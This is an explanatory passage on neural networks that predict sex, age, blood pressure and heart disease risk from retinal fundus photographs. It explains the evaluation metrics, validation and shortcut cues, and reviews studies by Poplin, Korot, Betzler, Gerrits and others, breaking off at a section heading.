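# Models that predict health traits from medical scans when no one can say what they look at

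## What it means for a model to read a trait that doctors cannot see

In February 2018 researchers at Google published a neural network that predicts a person's sex from a fundus photograph, a colour photograph of the back of the eye. The preprint, *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017), reports an AUC of 0.97, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

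Ophthalmologists have examined living retinas since the middle of the nineteenth century, but they knew of no visible sign that distinguishes a man's from a woman's. Some of the network's other outputs were easier to accept. For instance, high blood pressure damages blood vessels, which are visible in the photograph. Nobody had a similar explanation for sex, and Korot, Pontikos and colleagues called the prediction "previously inconceivable to those who spent their careers looking at retinas" in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021). In an interview for Managed Healthcare Executive's *In AI vs. Humans, AI Can 'Surpass' and By Far* (2025), the ophthalmologist Alfredo Sadun of UCLA's Doheny Eye Institute said that he could only hope to be right 50% of the time at the same task, which is no better than guessing.

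Predicting sex from a scan has no medical use, as Korot and colleagues stress, because a clinic already has the patient's sex on file. But it makes a fairly clean test case, because the label is rarely in doubt and textbooks describe no sign that would easily explain a network's correct predictions. "Sex" in these studies means the sex recorded in the dataset. In UK Biobank, a large British research cohort, that record comes from a central registry, with corrections by some participants.

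### What a fundus photograph shows

A fundus camera sends a flash through the pupil and records the returning light as a round, orange-red picture, usually covering a field of 30 to 50 degrees. *A review on automatic analysis techniques for color fundus photographs* describes the optic disc as a bright oval patch where the nerve fibres leave the eye and the major arteries and veins enter and exit. The disc lies on the side towards the nose. The macula, a darker round spot near the middle of the picture, serves sharp central vision and has the fovea at its centre. The main vessels leave the disc and branch as they curve above and below the macula.

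The camera stores a red, a green and a blue value for each point. According to Jeong, Hong and Han (2022), in *Review of Machine Learning Applications Using Retinal Fundus Images*, blue light brings out the front layers of the retina, green light shows more of what lies below the surface, and red light carries information about the choroid, the layer of vessels behind the retina. The image is flat, so a difference in the thickness of a layer may appear only as a slight change of shade.

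Doctors read a photograph of the retina by looking for named signs. Diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina, first appears as microaneurysms, which are round red spots 25 to 100 thousandths of a millimetre across. White "cotton wool" patches, bleeding and yellowish deposits of leaked fat and protein appear later. A swollen optic disc can point to raised pressure inside the skull. A trainee can learn each of these signs from an atlas, but the atlas lists no sign of a patient's sex.

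### How an image network learns

A computer stores the photograph as grids of numbers, one grid per colour, with values typically from 0 for dark to 255 for bright. Researchers have mostly analysed such grids with convolutional neural networks, which learn their own features from labelled examples instead of being given them. *Convolutional neural networks* (Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues, 2018) describes the basic operation. A small grid of weights called the kernel, often three by three, slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products.

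A 3×3 kernel with 1s in its left column, 0s in the middle and −1s in the right detects vertical edges. Over an evenly coloured patch, the products cancel and the sum is 0. Over a patch with pixel values of 180 down the left side and 60 down the right, as at the edge of a dark vessel, the sum is 3 × 180 − 3 × 60 = 360. A network has many layers of kernels, and each layer takes the previous layer's sums as its input, so later layers respond to combinations of edges, then to combinations of those. The last layer produces one score between 0 and 1, for example for "female".

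A training program, not a person, sets the weights. Poplin and colleagues describe the procedure for their network, which had 22 million weights. The weights start as random values, so the first predictions are worthless. The program then compares the network's prediction for an image with the known label, changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this for image after image.

The size of each change follows from a formula that Yamashita and colleagues give:

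w := w − α × ∂L/∂w

Here w is a weight, L is the loss (a number that measures how wrong the prediction was), ∂L/∂w is how steeply the loss rises as that weight rises, and α is the learning rate, a small number the engineers set beforehand. Suppose the network gives a woman's photograph a score of 0.40 for "female". A common loss is the negative logarithm of the score for the correct answer, which here is 0.92. If the slope for some weight is −0.5 and the learning rate is 0.01, that weight goes up by 0.005. After millions of such changes across all the weights, the score for this photograph might be 0.41 and the loss 0.89. Training on the next photographs then changes the weights in other ways. In practice, the program averages the slope over a small batch of images before each step.

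The label is the program's only guidance during training. The program is not told what a disc or a vessel is, and any pattern in the pixels that helps lower the loss can end up in the weights, whether it comes from the eye or the equipment. A network this large can also fit accidental patterns in its training images that will never recur, which is called overfitting. Researchers therefore keep some images out of training. They use one part of these to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep, and ideally use the other only once, for the final test. Machine-learning researchers usually call the first part the "validation set", but in medicine "validation" means the final test, so Poplin and colleagues called theirs the "tune" set.

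### What the scores mean

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) defines the AUC as the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has the trait than to a randomly chosen person who does not. For example, three women might receive scores for "female" of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two men might receive 0.6 and 0.2. The woman scores higher in five of the six woman–man pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

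Accuracy, the share of correct answers, also needs a threshold. If every score above 0.5 counts as "female", the model is wrong about the woman at 0.4 and the man at 0.6, so its accuracy is three out of five, or 60%. Raising the threshold to 0.65 increases the accuracy to 80% but leaves the AUC unchanged. The two measures are easy to confuse. Sadun says Google's engineers could establish sex "97% of the time", but the published 0.97 is an AUC. If the groups of men and women are equally large and their scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.97 corresponds to an accuracy of about 91%.

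Accuracy misleads most when the trait is rare. If 2 people in 100 will have a heart attack, a model that predicts no heart attack for everyone is 98% accurate and has an AUC of 0.5. But the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every predicted risk leaves it unchanged, even though a patient correctly given a risk of 20% would now be given 10%. There is also no fixed threshold for a good AUC. Riley and colleagues point out that 0.8 might count as high in fields with strong predictors, and 0.6 where prediction is harder.

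For a quantity such as age, studies report the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between predicted and true values. If four people aged 40, 50, 60 and 70 are predicted to be 43, 49, 58 and 66, the gaps are 3, 1, 2 and 4 years, and the mean absolute error is 2.5 years. Whether that is good depends on the error one would get without looking at the image. Guessing the group's mean age of 55 for everyone gives gaps of 15, 5, 5 and 15 years, an average of 10, so the model has removed three quarters of the error. But if the four people were aged 53, 54, 56 and 57, guessing 55 for everyone would give an error of 1.5 years, which is lower than the model's 2.5 even though it takes no skill.

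A mean absolute error is hard to interpret without a baseline. A model that learns nothing can give everyone the median age, and its error shrinks as the age range of the sample narrows, so errors from different studies can't be compared directly. *Mind the gap* (de Lange, Anatürk and colleagues, 2022) discusses this problem for ages predicted from brain scans. Poplin and colleagues report the error from guessing the mean beside each of their own errors, and it is worth checking whether other papers do the same.

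These scores mean little unless we know who the model was tested on. External validation means testing a model on people, cameras and clinics that were not part of its training. Suppose a clinic has two cameras, and 900 of its 1,000 women were photographed with camera A and 900 of its 1,000 men with camera B. A network that detects only the slight tint of each camera can predict sex correctly for 1,800 of the 2,000 people, or 90%. Testing it on a random fifth of the photographs, held out from training, would not reveal the problem, because that fifth would have about the same imbalance between cameras. At a hospital with one camera and equal numbers of men and women, the network would give the same answer for everyone, and its accuracy would fall to 50%.

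In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) object to calling the two halves of a randomly split dataset "independent", because both come from the same source even though no patient is in both. Google used four fifths of its UK Biobank data for training and the remaining fifth for testing, so by this standard that part of its test was internal. Passing one external test does not permanently validate a model either. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that performance will vary between places and over time, so claims about a model should be limited to the places and periods in which it has been tested.

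### Three claims that get run together

A statement such as "the network sees something that doctors cannot" may mean that people cannot do the task by eye, that nobody knows which property of the image carries the information, or that nobody knows how the network computes its answer. Any one of these can be true when the other two are false. They are easy to confuse because all three seemed true in 2018 of predicting sex from retinal images.

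Doctors may be unable to see a trait in a scan even when researchers know exactly what the model measures. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* belongs to a line of research that uses no deep network. The researchers measure named features, such as the angles of the vessels, the shape of the disc and the colour around it, and combine them in a logistic regression, which multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results. Anyone can read the list of features and redo the sum. If one such feature, the average green value beside the disc, were 92 in women and 90 in men, a program that averages ten thousand pixels could detect that difference across many people. A doctor would be very unlikely to notice a difference of two steps out of 256, and even less likely to combine a dozen such differences mentally.

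Diabetic retinopathy is the opposite case. Doctors grade it by eye, and they know what carries the information because visible lesions define the grade. When a deep network with millions of weights produces the grade, they can inspect every multiplication, but they lack a description of the computation short enough for a person to follow. Lesions are enough for a doctor, but that does not prove that this particular network uses them, since it might rely partly on something else that accompanies the disease. Even for a task that people do well, knowing which property carries the information is not enough to establish which property a model uses.

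The property a model uses can also be the only thing we don't know. People can sort photographs of faces by sex at a glance, but they often struggle to say what they go by. A very simple model for the same job might have one weight per pixel. It would multiply each pixel's brightness by its weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. If it worked, the whole computation would fit in a table, but someone would still have to work out whether those thousands of weights measure the jaw, the eyebrows, the hairstyle or the photographer's lighting.

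If researchers found a measurable difference between male and female retinas, doctors might still be unable to see it. Even if doctors learned to see it, that would not show that the network relies on it.

### Location, property and cause

The phrase "what the model looks at" can mean either a region of the image or the feature of that region that the model uses. In Google's announcement of the 2018 results, *Assessing Cardiovascular Risk Factors with Computer Vision*, Peng (2018) wrote that the algorithm "paid more attention to blood vessels" when it predicted blood pressure. The evidence was a heat map, an overlay that marks the image regions a method rates as important to a prediction. A University of British Columbia news item about later work on the retina similarly refers to the parts that "the AI focused on". Both phrases borrow from human looking. A person who stares at a vessel is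 usually examining something about it, but a heat map shows only the location.

Suppose an overlay for sex highlights the optic disc. The overlay gives only a location, and it would look the same whether the network used the disc's size, oval shape, brightness, the pigment around its rim, the angle at which vessels leave it, or how sharply its edge is in focus. Even if further work shows that brightness matters, the cause of the difference in brightness is still unknown. The tissue may differ between the sexes, which would be a finding about anatomy. Or one clinic may have used a stronger flash and also seen more women. In that case, the network is using a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the dataset but is not the sign the developers meant it to use.

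The location, the property and the cause each require a different experiment. To test the location, researchers can cover the disc and measure how much the prediction changes. To test the property, they can change the disc's brightness without changing its shape. To test the cause, they need more than the original image. For instance, they can photograph the same people with two cameras.

Researchers also need not find the location first, then the property, then the cause. If a model's predictions of sex fail once men and women are photographed with the same camera, researchers have learned that the cause was technical, perhaps without finding which feature of the picture identified the camera. Some properties have no single location. The distance between the disc and the fovea depends on where both are, and the average colour of the photograph depends on every pixel. If a network relies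 on a property like these, a map with one bright spot cannot properly represent it, however accurately the software drew the map.

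## Accuracy studies of sex, age and other traits

The most common kind of study in this field compares a network's predictions with the recorded traits of people whose photographs it was not trained on. Other researchers still measure their results against Google's study, mainly because of its size. In that study, Poplin and colleagues trained networks on 1,779,020 photographs of 284,335 people. Of these people, 48,101 came from UK Biobank, and most of them were white and did not have diabetes. The other 236,234 came from EyePACS, an American service that screens for diabetic eye disease, and most of them were Hispanic and had diabetes. The researchers then tested their networks on 12,026 other people from UK Biobank and 999 from EyePACS.

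They used two versions of Inception-v3, a standard convolutional network design. One predicted sex and smoking, and the other predicted quantities: age, blood pressure, body mass index and HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past few months. They averaged the predictions of ten networks trained on the same data, because each network makes somewhat different mistakes and some of these cancel out in the average.

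### The 2018 results beside their baselines

For quantities, Poplin and colleagues also report R², the share of the variation between people that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − (sum of the squared errors) / (sum of the squared errors from guessing the mean)

In the earlier example, four people aged 40, 50, 60 and 70 received predictions of 43, 49, 58 and 66. The squared errors add up to 30, compared with 500 for guessing the mean age of 55 each time, so R² is 1 − 30/500, or 0.94. Guessing the mean gives an R² of 0. The baselines in the table are an AUC of 0.50 and, for quantities, the mean absolute error from guessing the mean.

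| Trait | Test group | Network | Baseline | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | UK Biobank | AUC 0.97 | 0.50 | – |
| Sex | EyePACS | AUC 0.97 | 0.50 | – |
| Current smoking | UK Biobank | AUC 0.71 | 0.50 | – |
| Age | UK Biobank | 3.26 years | 7.06 years | 0.74 |
| Age | EyePACS | 3.42 years | 8.48 years | 0.82 |
| Systolic blood pressure | UK Biobank | 11.35 mmHg | 14.57 mmHg | 0.36 |
| Diastolic blood pressure | UK Biobank | 6.42 mmHg | 7.83 mmHg | 0.32 |
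| Body mass index | UK Biobank | 3.29 | 3.62 | 0.13 |
| HbA1c | EyePACS | 1.39 points | 1.67 points | 0.09 |

The model predicts sex and age well. In both groups, its age error is less than half of what guessing would give. The error is slightly larger in EyePACS, but R² is also higher, because the patients' ages there varied more and were harder to guess.

The network was much less accurate on the other traits, removing about 22% of the guessing error for systolic pressure (the upper of the two numbers in a reading) and 9% for body mass index. Its predictions of systolic pressure rose with the true values up to about 150 mmHg and then levelled off, so it underestimated pressure in the patients with the highest readings, who most need treatment. Even without the network, doctors can typically tell the retina of a patient with severe high blood pressure from a normal one, according to Peng.

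For HbA1c, the average error was 17% lower than the baseline, but an R² of 0.09 means that the predictions explain only 9% of the variation. One possible reason for the difference is that some very high HbA1c readings pull the mean upwards. A model that predicted a value somewhat below the mean for everyone would then have a lower average error than the baseline without learning anything from the image.

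With an AUC of 0.71 for smoking, most of the people a network flags as smokers can still be non-smokers. Peng wrote that the algorithm could tell a smoker's retina from a non-smoker's "71% of the time", which is true when it compares one smoker with one non-smoker. A clinic sees one person at a time, and only about 10% of the UK Biobank test group smoked. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold halfway between the two peaks classifies about 65% of each group correctly. Among 1,000 people, the network would flag 65 of the 100 smokers and about 313 of the 900 non-smokers, so about five out of six people flagged would not smoke.

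The preprint gives the error for systolic pressure as 11.23 mmHg in the abstract and 11.35 in the table, with a confidence interval of 11.18 to 11.51. The journal version, *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors in Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2018), gives 11.23 in the abstract and no longer mentions HbA1c there. The difference is too small to matter, since either error is only a modest improvement on the baseline of 14.57.

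Later work on blood pressure shows why the baseline matters. *Non-Contact Optical Blood Pressure Biometry Using AI-Based Analysis of Non-Mydriatic Fundus Imaging* reports a systolic error of 9.81 mmHg, also in UK Biobank. EMJ's *AI Retinal Imaging for Blood Pressure Biometry* puts the size of that study at more than 105,000 images from over 51,000 people. But the model's R² is 0.36, the same as Google's team found. Together with the preprint's mean squared error of 165, that implies a standard deviation in systolic pressure of about 16 mmHg, compared with 18.3 in Google's test group. The newer model had a lower error mostly because blood pressure varied less in its test group.

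### Predicting one trait by way of another

Predicting the mean for everyone is an easy baseline to beat. Blood pressure tends to rise with age, so a network that can estimate age from a photograph can predict blood pressure better than the mean does without using any sign of blood pressure itself. A stricter comparison is with a model that is given no image, only the person's age, sex and other basic facts.

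*Predicting Anemia from Fundus Images* (2019), another Google study, compared three models for predicting haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, on 11,388 people from UK Biobank. The model that used only the photograph had a mean absolute error of 0.73 grams per decilitre. The model that used only facts about the person, including age, sex, ethnicity and blood pressure, had an error of 0.67. The model that used both had an error of 0.63.

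Men have more haemoglobin than women on average, and the 2018 results show that a photograph is enough to predict sex. Much of the image-only model's accuracy could therefore come from sex and age. The 6% fall in error, from 0.67 to 0.63, is better evidence that the photograph adds information about the blood, although the improvement is small. Poplin and colleagues did not report this kind of comparison for blood pressure, smoking or HbA1c, so it is unclear how much their networks improved on predictions from age and sex alone.

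*Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (Prenner, 2021), a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, repeated much of the Google work on UK Biobank. Prenner sharpened the contrast of the photographs and combined the predictions from each person's two eyes. R² for age rose to 0.81, from Google's 0.74 in the same cohort, but R² for systolic pressure rose only to 0.39. It was 0.06 for HbA1c and 0.02 for total cholesterol, and Prenner concludes that photographs from this cohort have limited value for predicting either. So a network other than Google's also predicted some traits much better than others.

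### Tests on outside photographs

The EyePACS part of Google's test was internal, like the UK Biobank part. The test group was a random sample of patients screened between May and October 2015. The training photographs came from the same service between 2007 and 2015, but no patient was in both sets.

In 2020 Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues wrote in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result for sex. Korot and colleagues did so a year later with an unusual method. The doctors on the team, without writing any code, uploaded UK Biobank photographs to a Google service that automatically chooses the network's design and settings. The model was trained on 173,819 photographs of 84,743 people (the abstract gives 84,743 as the number of photographs).

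The network was trained on earlier photographs and tested on later ones. On 1,287 test photographs, the AUC was 0.93 and the accuracy 86.5%. Answering "female" every time would have been right for 56%. Two research papers repeat Sadun's mistake of reporting Google's AUC as an accuracy of 97%: *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* and *Investigating the capability of deep learning models to predict age*, a study of images of the front of the eye.

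Korot and colleagues ran an external test on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Accuracy fell to 78.6%, while always answering "female" would have scored 54.2%. The network was right about 83.9% of the women but only 72.2% of the men. This was a fairly easy external test, since both sets of photographs came from Britain and from Topcon cameras, though the camera models differed. The researchers also could not rule out that some people were in both datasets, because the records were anonymous.

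Other networks have done worse on data from new sources. Prenner summarises a study by Rim and colleagues in which the AUC for sex was 0.96 on the internal test and 0.80 on UK Biobank. R² fell from 0.83 to 0.51 for age, from 0.42 to 0.08 for height and from 0.56 to 0.06 for haemoglobin. An AUC of 0.80 is well above chance, so some of what the network learned about sex applied to the new population, but almost none of what it learned about haemoglobin did. By contrast, Prenner cites a test in which Google's model performed similarly on Asian patients. Google trained on photographs from hundreds of clinics and several makes of camera, which may have helped, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

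### Which part of the retina matters

Accuracy at Moorfields fell mostly in photographs that showed disease at the fovea, which Korot and colleagues defined as any lesion reaching into a central zone around it. Of the 252 photographs, 108 showed such disease, and the network classified 75 of them correctly (69.4%). It classified 123 of the other 144 correctly (85.4%), which is almost as good as in UK Biobank. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for the patients' ages, and they concluded that the fovea may be important for predicting sex.

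This is a reasonable guess, but patients with disease at the fovea often have disease elsewhere in the retina. The network had also trained on mostly healthy eyes, so any unfamiliar lesion might have disrupted its predictions. A better comparison would use two groups of equally diseased eyes, with the fovea affected in only one group.

Korot and colleagues also tested their network on 714 UK Biobank photographs that two retina specialists had rejected. The specialists had excluded about a third of the test photographs because the disc, macula or main vessels were not clear enough, or because the image was too poor to rule out tiny lesions. The network was still correct for 77.0% of the 714, which is hard to reconcile with any explanation that relies on fine detail. The team suggests that the network responds to slight variations in brightness that people can't distinguish.

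Betzler, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning*, trained networks to predict gender from photographs of different parts of the retina. They had 172,170 photographs of 9,956 Malay, Indian and Chinese adults in Singapore, all aged 40 or over. Some photographs were centred on the optic disc, some on the macula and some on more peripheral areas. The team trained a separate network for each type and held back a fifth of the photographs for testing, with no person in both the training and test sets.

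| Centre of the photograph | AUC, under 65 | AUC, 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Optic disc | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Macula | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Periphery | 0.85 | 0.76 |

The disc-centred photographs gave the best results in both age groups. They were only slightly better than the macula-centred ones, and a photograph centred on the disc or the macula usually shows both. The peripheral photographs did worse by a larger margin, but that could be because the team had only 26,834 of them for training, about half as many as of each other type.

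They then picked out the 649 peripheral test photographs that did not show the disc. The AUC for these was 0.69, well above guessing. Betzler and colleagues infer that the disc is the main structure such networks use. But nearly all peripheral photographs include the disc, so training did little to make the network learn what else distinguishes the sexes. A network trained only on photographs without a disc might score higher than 0.69. The result is good evidence that this network depended on the disc or something near it, and weaker evidence that the rest of the retina carries little information about sex.

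Korot and colleagues point to the fovea and Betzler and colleagues to the optic disc. Both could be right, since a network can use both regions. Betzler and colleagues think this is likely but say they cannot tell which region matters more.

In their study, the AUC also depended on whether it was calculated per photograph or per person. It was 0.87 for a single photograph and 0.94 when the roughly ten photographs from a person's examination were combined. This difference alone makes it unfair to compare Google's 0.97 with Betzler's 0.87. The AUC also varied by ethnicity and age. On disc-centred photographs, it was 0.91 for Malay and Chinese participants and 0.88 for Indian participants. Across all photographs of a person, it was 0.96 for those under 65 and 0.90 for older people. Prenner reports that Kim and colleagues found no such decline with age in a Korean hospital's photographs, so the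 decline may not occur everywhere.

### Small datasets and foundation models

More recent studies have used much smaller and more carefully balanced sets of photographs. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, began with 9,944 EyePACS photographs of eyes with diabetic retinopathy. They kept 2,967 so that the men and women had similar ages, ethnic backgrounds, HbA1c levels and severity of disease. This matching keeps a network from using differences in those traits to predict sex. If the men in a dataset were ten years older than the women, for example, a network could predict sex fairly well from signs of age.

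A network first trained to classify ordinary pictures, then trained on 2,071 photographs, predicted sex with an AUC of 0.72. One first trained to predict sex from healthy retinas reached 0.75, with an accuracy of 69%. Delavari and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which ophthalmologists did no better than chance. The network therefore still outperforms people after the matching, although only modestly here.

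The researchers list their result beside earlier ones:

| Study | Training photographs | AUC for sex |
|---|---|---|
| Poplin and colleagues | 1,779,020 | 0.97 |
| Korot and colleagues | 173,819 | 0.93 |
| Delavari and colleagues, earlier study | 3,306 | 0.73 |
| Berk and colleagues, first dataset | 2,170 | 0.60 |
| Delavari and colleagues (2025) | 2,071 | 0.75 |
| Berk and colleagues, second dataset | 1,746 | 0.71 |

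More photographs generally go with better predictions, as expected if the differences between the sexes are faint and spread over many features. But the datasets also differ in quality, health and population, and the results of the four small studies range from 0.60 to 0.75 with no clear order. Delavari and colleagues suggest that diabetic retinopathy may look different in men and women, which would explain why their network did comparatively well. The confidence intervals overlap, so the differences in results could also be due to chance, particularly with a test set of 448 photographs.

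Foundation models offer another way to deal with the shortage of labelled photographs. A foundation model is a large network that first learns from a huge collection of images without a particular task, often by filling in hidden parts of them. Researchers can then train a small predictor on the numbers the model uses to represent each image. Wakefield-Skórniewska and Papież (2026), in *Evaluation of Clinically Steerable Retinal Image Generation from Foundation Model Latent Spaces*, examined four such models for the retina on UK Biobank photographs. They report strong predictions of sex, age and high blood pressure from all four, and weaker ones of body mass index. The result for sex and age is less surprising for one of the models, PRETI, because its developers had supplied each patient's age and sex during the initial training.

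Wakefield-Skórniewska and Papież also trained small conventional networks on photographs reduced to 256 by 256 pixels. On real test photographs, these had an accuracy of 72.5% for sex and an R² of 0.62 for age, well below what Korot and Prenner had achieved with the same cohort. The researchers then passed the photographs through software that compresses an image and rebuilds it. Accuracy for sex fell slightly, to 69.5%, but R² for age dropped to 0.40. They suspect that the age network had relied partly on artefacts of the imaging process that the rebuilding removed. But it might equally have relied on real anatomical detail too fine to survive compression, such as the smallest vessels, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

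Claims about other traits keep appearing, sometimes with less evidence. The University of Florida's *Retinal photographs can help predict Alzheimer's disease risk factors* (2026) describes a model trained on photographs of more than 40,000 people in a British databank. The university says the model "accurately predicted" sex, blood pressure, smoking, alcohol use and insomnia, but the announcement includes no accuracy figures or baselines. Insomnia is probably harder to predict than sex, and earlier AUCs for smoking alone range from 0.64 in Korot's study to 0.86 in one by Vaghefi and colleagues that Prenner describes.

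### Other scans, and what people can do with them

A fundus photograph is a flat image of the retina, while optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses reflected light to produce cross-sections of its layers. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* describes a study by Munk and colleagues that predicted sex from both kinds of image. The AUC was 0.80 for fundus photographs, 0.84 for single OCT sections and 0.90 for whole OCT volumes. OCT may have done better because it shows the depth of the layers, or volumes may have helped by giving the network more images of each eye.

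Researchers also know of some candidate signs of sex in OCT scans. Korot and colleagues cite studies that found differences between men and women in the thickness of the retina and of the choroid behind it. A doctor can measure thickness on an OCT scan, but a difference in averages does little to help identify one patient's sex if the two groups overlap widely.

Textbooks, by contrast, describe visible sex differences in both chest X-rays and brain scans. A chest X-ray often shows the outline of the breasts, and men have larger rib cages on average, so radiologists can often tell a patient's sex by eye. Men's brains are also larger on average, so size alone predicts sex better than chance. With age, the brain shrinks and its fluid-filled spaces widen, so a radiologist can at least tell a typical young brain from a typical old one. Networks can also predict race from X-rays, although radiologists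 know of no sign for it.

If a network predicts sex from a brain scan, brain size is the first explanation to rule out. Researchers can scale all the brains to the same volume, retrain the network and see how much of the accuracy remains. To run an equivalent test on fundus photographs, they would first need a candidate sign to remove.

### What follows from a high score

A network's prediction depends only on the pixels it receives, so if the pixels had no connection with sex, no network could reliably reach an AUC above 0.5 on people it had not trained on. Google's network reached 0.97 on 12,026 people (confidence interval 0.966 to 0.971), which means the photographs in this dataset carry information about sex. Korot's test at Moorfields and Betzler's in Singapore make it very unlikely that this is peculiar to one collection.

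A low score is much weaker evidence than a high one, because a model can miss information that the image contains. Korot and colleagues failed to predict age from UK Biobank photographs because their software accepted only categories and they had to sort people into age bands. Google's network predicted age to within 3.26 years on average in the same cohort. Each accuracy figure is therefore a minimum estimate of how well a trait can be predicted, and a better network might predict blood pressure or HbA1c more accurately than any has so far.

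A model that predicts sex from retinal photographs would get the same score whether the information came from the shape of the optic disc, the colour of the retina or the way men and women tend to sit at the camera. Even a test on images from another clinic can't rule out a cue unrelated to the eye's anatomy if both clinics' images contain it.

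## Outcome studies of heart disease risk and retinal age

Heart attacks and strokes become more common with age, and in middle age men have more of them than women. A network that estimates age and sex from a photograph can therefore predict heart attacks and strokes to some extent, as it can blood pressure, without using any sign of disease in the vessels. Outcome studies follow people for years after the photograph and record who falls ill or dies. A link between a model's score and later illness does not by itself show that the model detects vascular disease.

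### Google's prediction of heart attacks and strokes

After predicting risk factors from the photographs, Poplin and colleagues trained a model to predict major adverse cardiovascular events within five years. The term usually covers heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular disease. Only UK Biobank had the necessary records, and its volunteers were relatively healthy, so there were just 631 events, 150 of them in the test group. The final comparison excluded people who had already had a cardiac event and included 105 cases among roughly 11,800 people.

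The researchers compared their model with SCORE, a European cardiovascular risk score. Such a score is a formula that estimates the chance of a heart attack or stroke from age, sex, blood pressure, smoking and similar facts. They also tested the facts one by one and in combination:

| Basis of the prediction | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Current smoking | 0.55 | 0.52–0.59 |
| Sex | 0.57 | 0.53–0.62 |
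| Body mass index | 0.62 | 0.56–0.67 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.66 | 0.61–0.71 |
| Age | 0.66 | 0.61–0.71 |
| Photograph | 0.70 | 0.65–0.74 |
| All five facts | 0.72 | 0.68–0.76 |
| SCORE | 0.72 | 0.67–0.76 |
| Photograph and SCORE | 0.72 | 0.67–0.76 |
| Photograph and all five facts | 0.73 | 0.69–0.77 |

The photograph alone scored higher than any single fact and almost as high as SCORE. But adding the photograph to SCORE left the AUC at 0.72, and adding it to the five facts raised their AUC by only 0.01. Poplin and colleagues argue that a photograph could help when the inputs for a risk score are missing. In one American heart registry, fewer than 30% of patients had all the inputs, mostly because the others lacked a cholesterol test. But the five facts in the table don't require a blood test, and together they reached an AUC of 0.72.

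The intervals are wide because there were only 105 cases. The interval for the photograph overlaps most of the interval for age, so the table does not establish that the photograph predicts better than age, or that the two are equally good. Because the team tested every model on the same people, a sample that happens to contain easy cases raises all the scores together. It would therefore be better to take the 2,000 random resamples that the team used for its intervals, subtract one model's AUC from the other's in each, and look at the spread of the differences. The preprint reports an interval for each AUC but none for a difference. The statement that the photograph was "comparable" to SCORE needs the same caution, since either could have a moderate advantage that these data would not reveal.

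The table has no row for age and sex together. If the two act independently and age follows bell curves of equal width in people with and without events, their AUCs of 0.66 and 0.57 combine to between 0.67 and 0.68. The network also predicted blood pressure, body mass index and smoking, though less accurately. A model that estimated all five roughly might well score about 0.70, slightly below the 0.72 from the measured values. So the result gives no particular reason to think the network found a new sign of vascular disease, although it does not rule one out.

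### How much of the prediction is age and sex

Gerrits, Elen and colleagues examined this problem for risk factors instead of later events in *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors* (2020). They used 12,000 photographs of 3,000 participants in the Qatar Biobank, whose average age was about 41. Each participant had two photographs per eye, one centred on the disc and one on the macula, and the researchers averaged the four predictions. The mean absolute error for age was 2.78 years and the AUC for sex was 0.97.

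They first compared the networks with a linear regression that used only age and sex. The networks, which used four retinal photographs per patient, had a higher R² for blood pressure, HbA1c, body mass index and total cholesterol, although the result for cholesterol was still poor, at 0.05 or less. The regression did better for every other measurement, including testosterone and relative fat mass, an estimate of body fat.

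A second comparison split the 600 people in the test group by age. R² for systolic pressure was 0.40 overall, but between 0.23 and 0.30 in the three groups under 50 and only 0.04 in people over 50. For HbA1c, it fell from 0.34 overall to 0.06 in people over 50 and to −0.14 in people under 30, where guessing the group's mean would have been more accurate than the network. R² tends to fall in any narrower group because there is less variation to predict. Still, 0.04 is very low, and doctors most need to estimate heart disease risk in people over 50.

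Testosterone is the clearest case. Men have more of it than women, and the difference is much larger than for haemoglobin. Suppose two women have levels of 1 and 2 and two men have levels of 16 and 20. A model that predicts 1.5 for each woman and 18 for each man has an R² of 0.97, even though it can't distinguish between the two women or between the two men. Gerrits and colleagues tested whether their network worked this way by training separate networks on women and on men. These networks had fewer photographs to train on, so the researchers also trained networks on a random half of the mixed sample for a fairer comparison.

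| R² for | Women only | Men only | Random half, both sexes | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| HbA1c | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Relative fat mass | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Testosterone | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Within one sex, predictions of testosterone lost almost all their accuracy, so the original network had essentially been predicting sex. Predictions of relative fat mass also became much less accurate. Predictions of age did not, as one would expect if the signs of age are much the same in men and women.

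Gerrits and colleagues conclude that the retina contains unique information about blood pressure, HbA1c and relative fat mass. This is reasonable for blood pressure and HbA1c, which the networks predicted better from photographs than a regression did from age and sex, although a straight-line regression may miss some of what age can predict. The evidence is weaker for relative fat mass. The networks trained on one sex could still use age, and the results for separate age groups still mixed men and women, so neither comparison removed the effects of age and sex together.

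### Testing what the image adds

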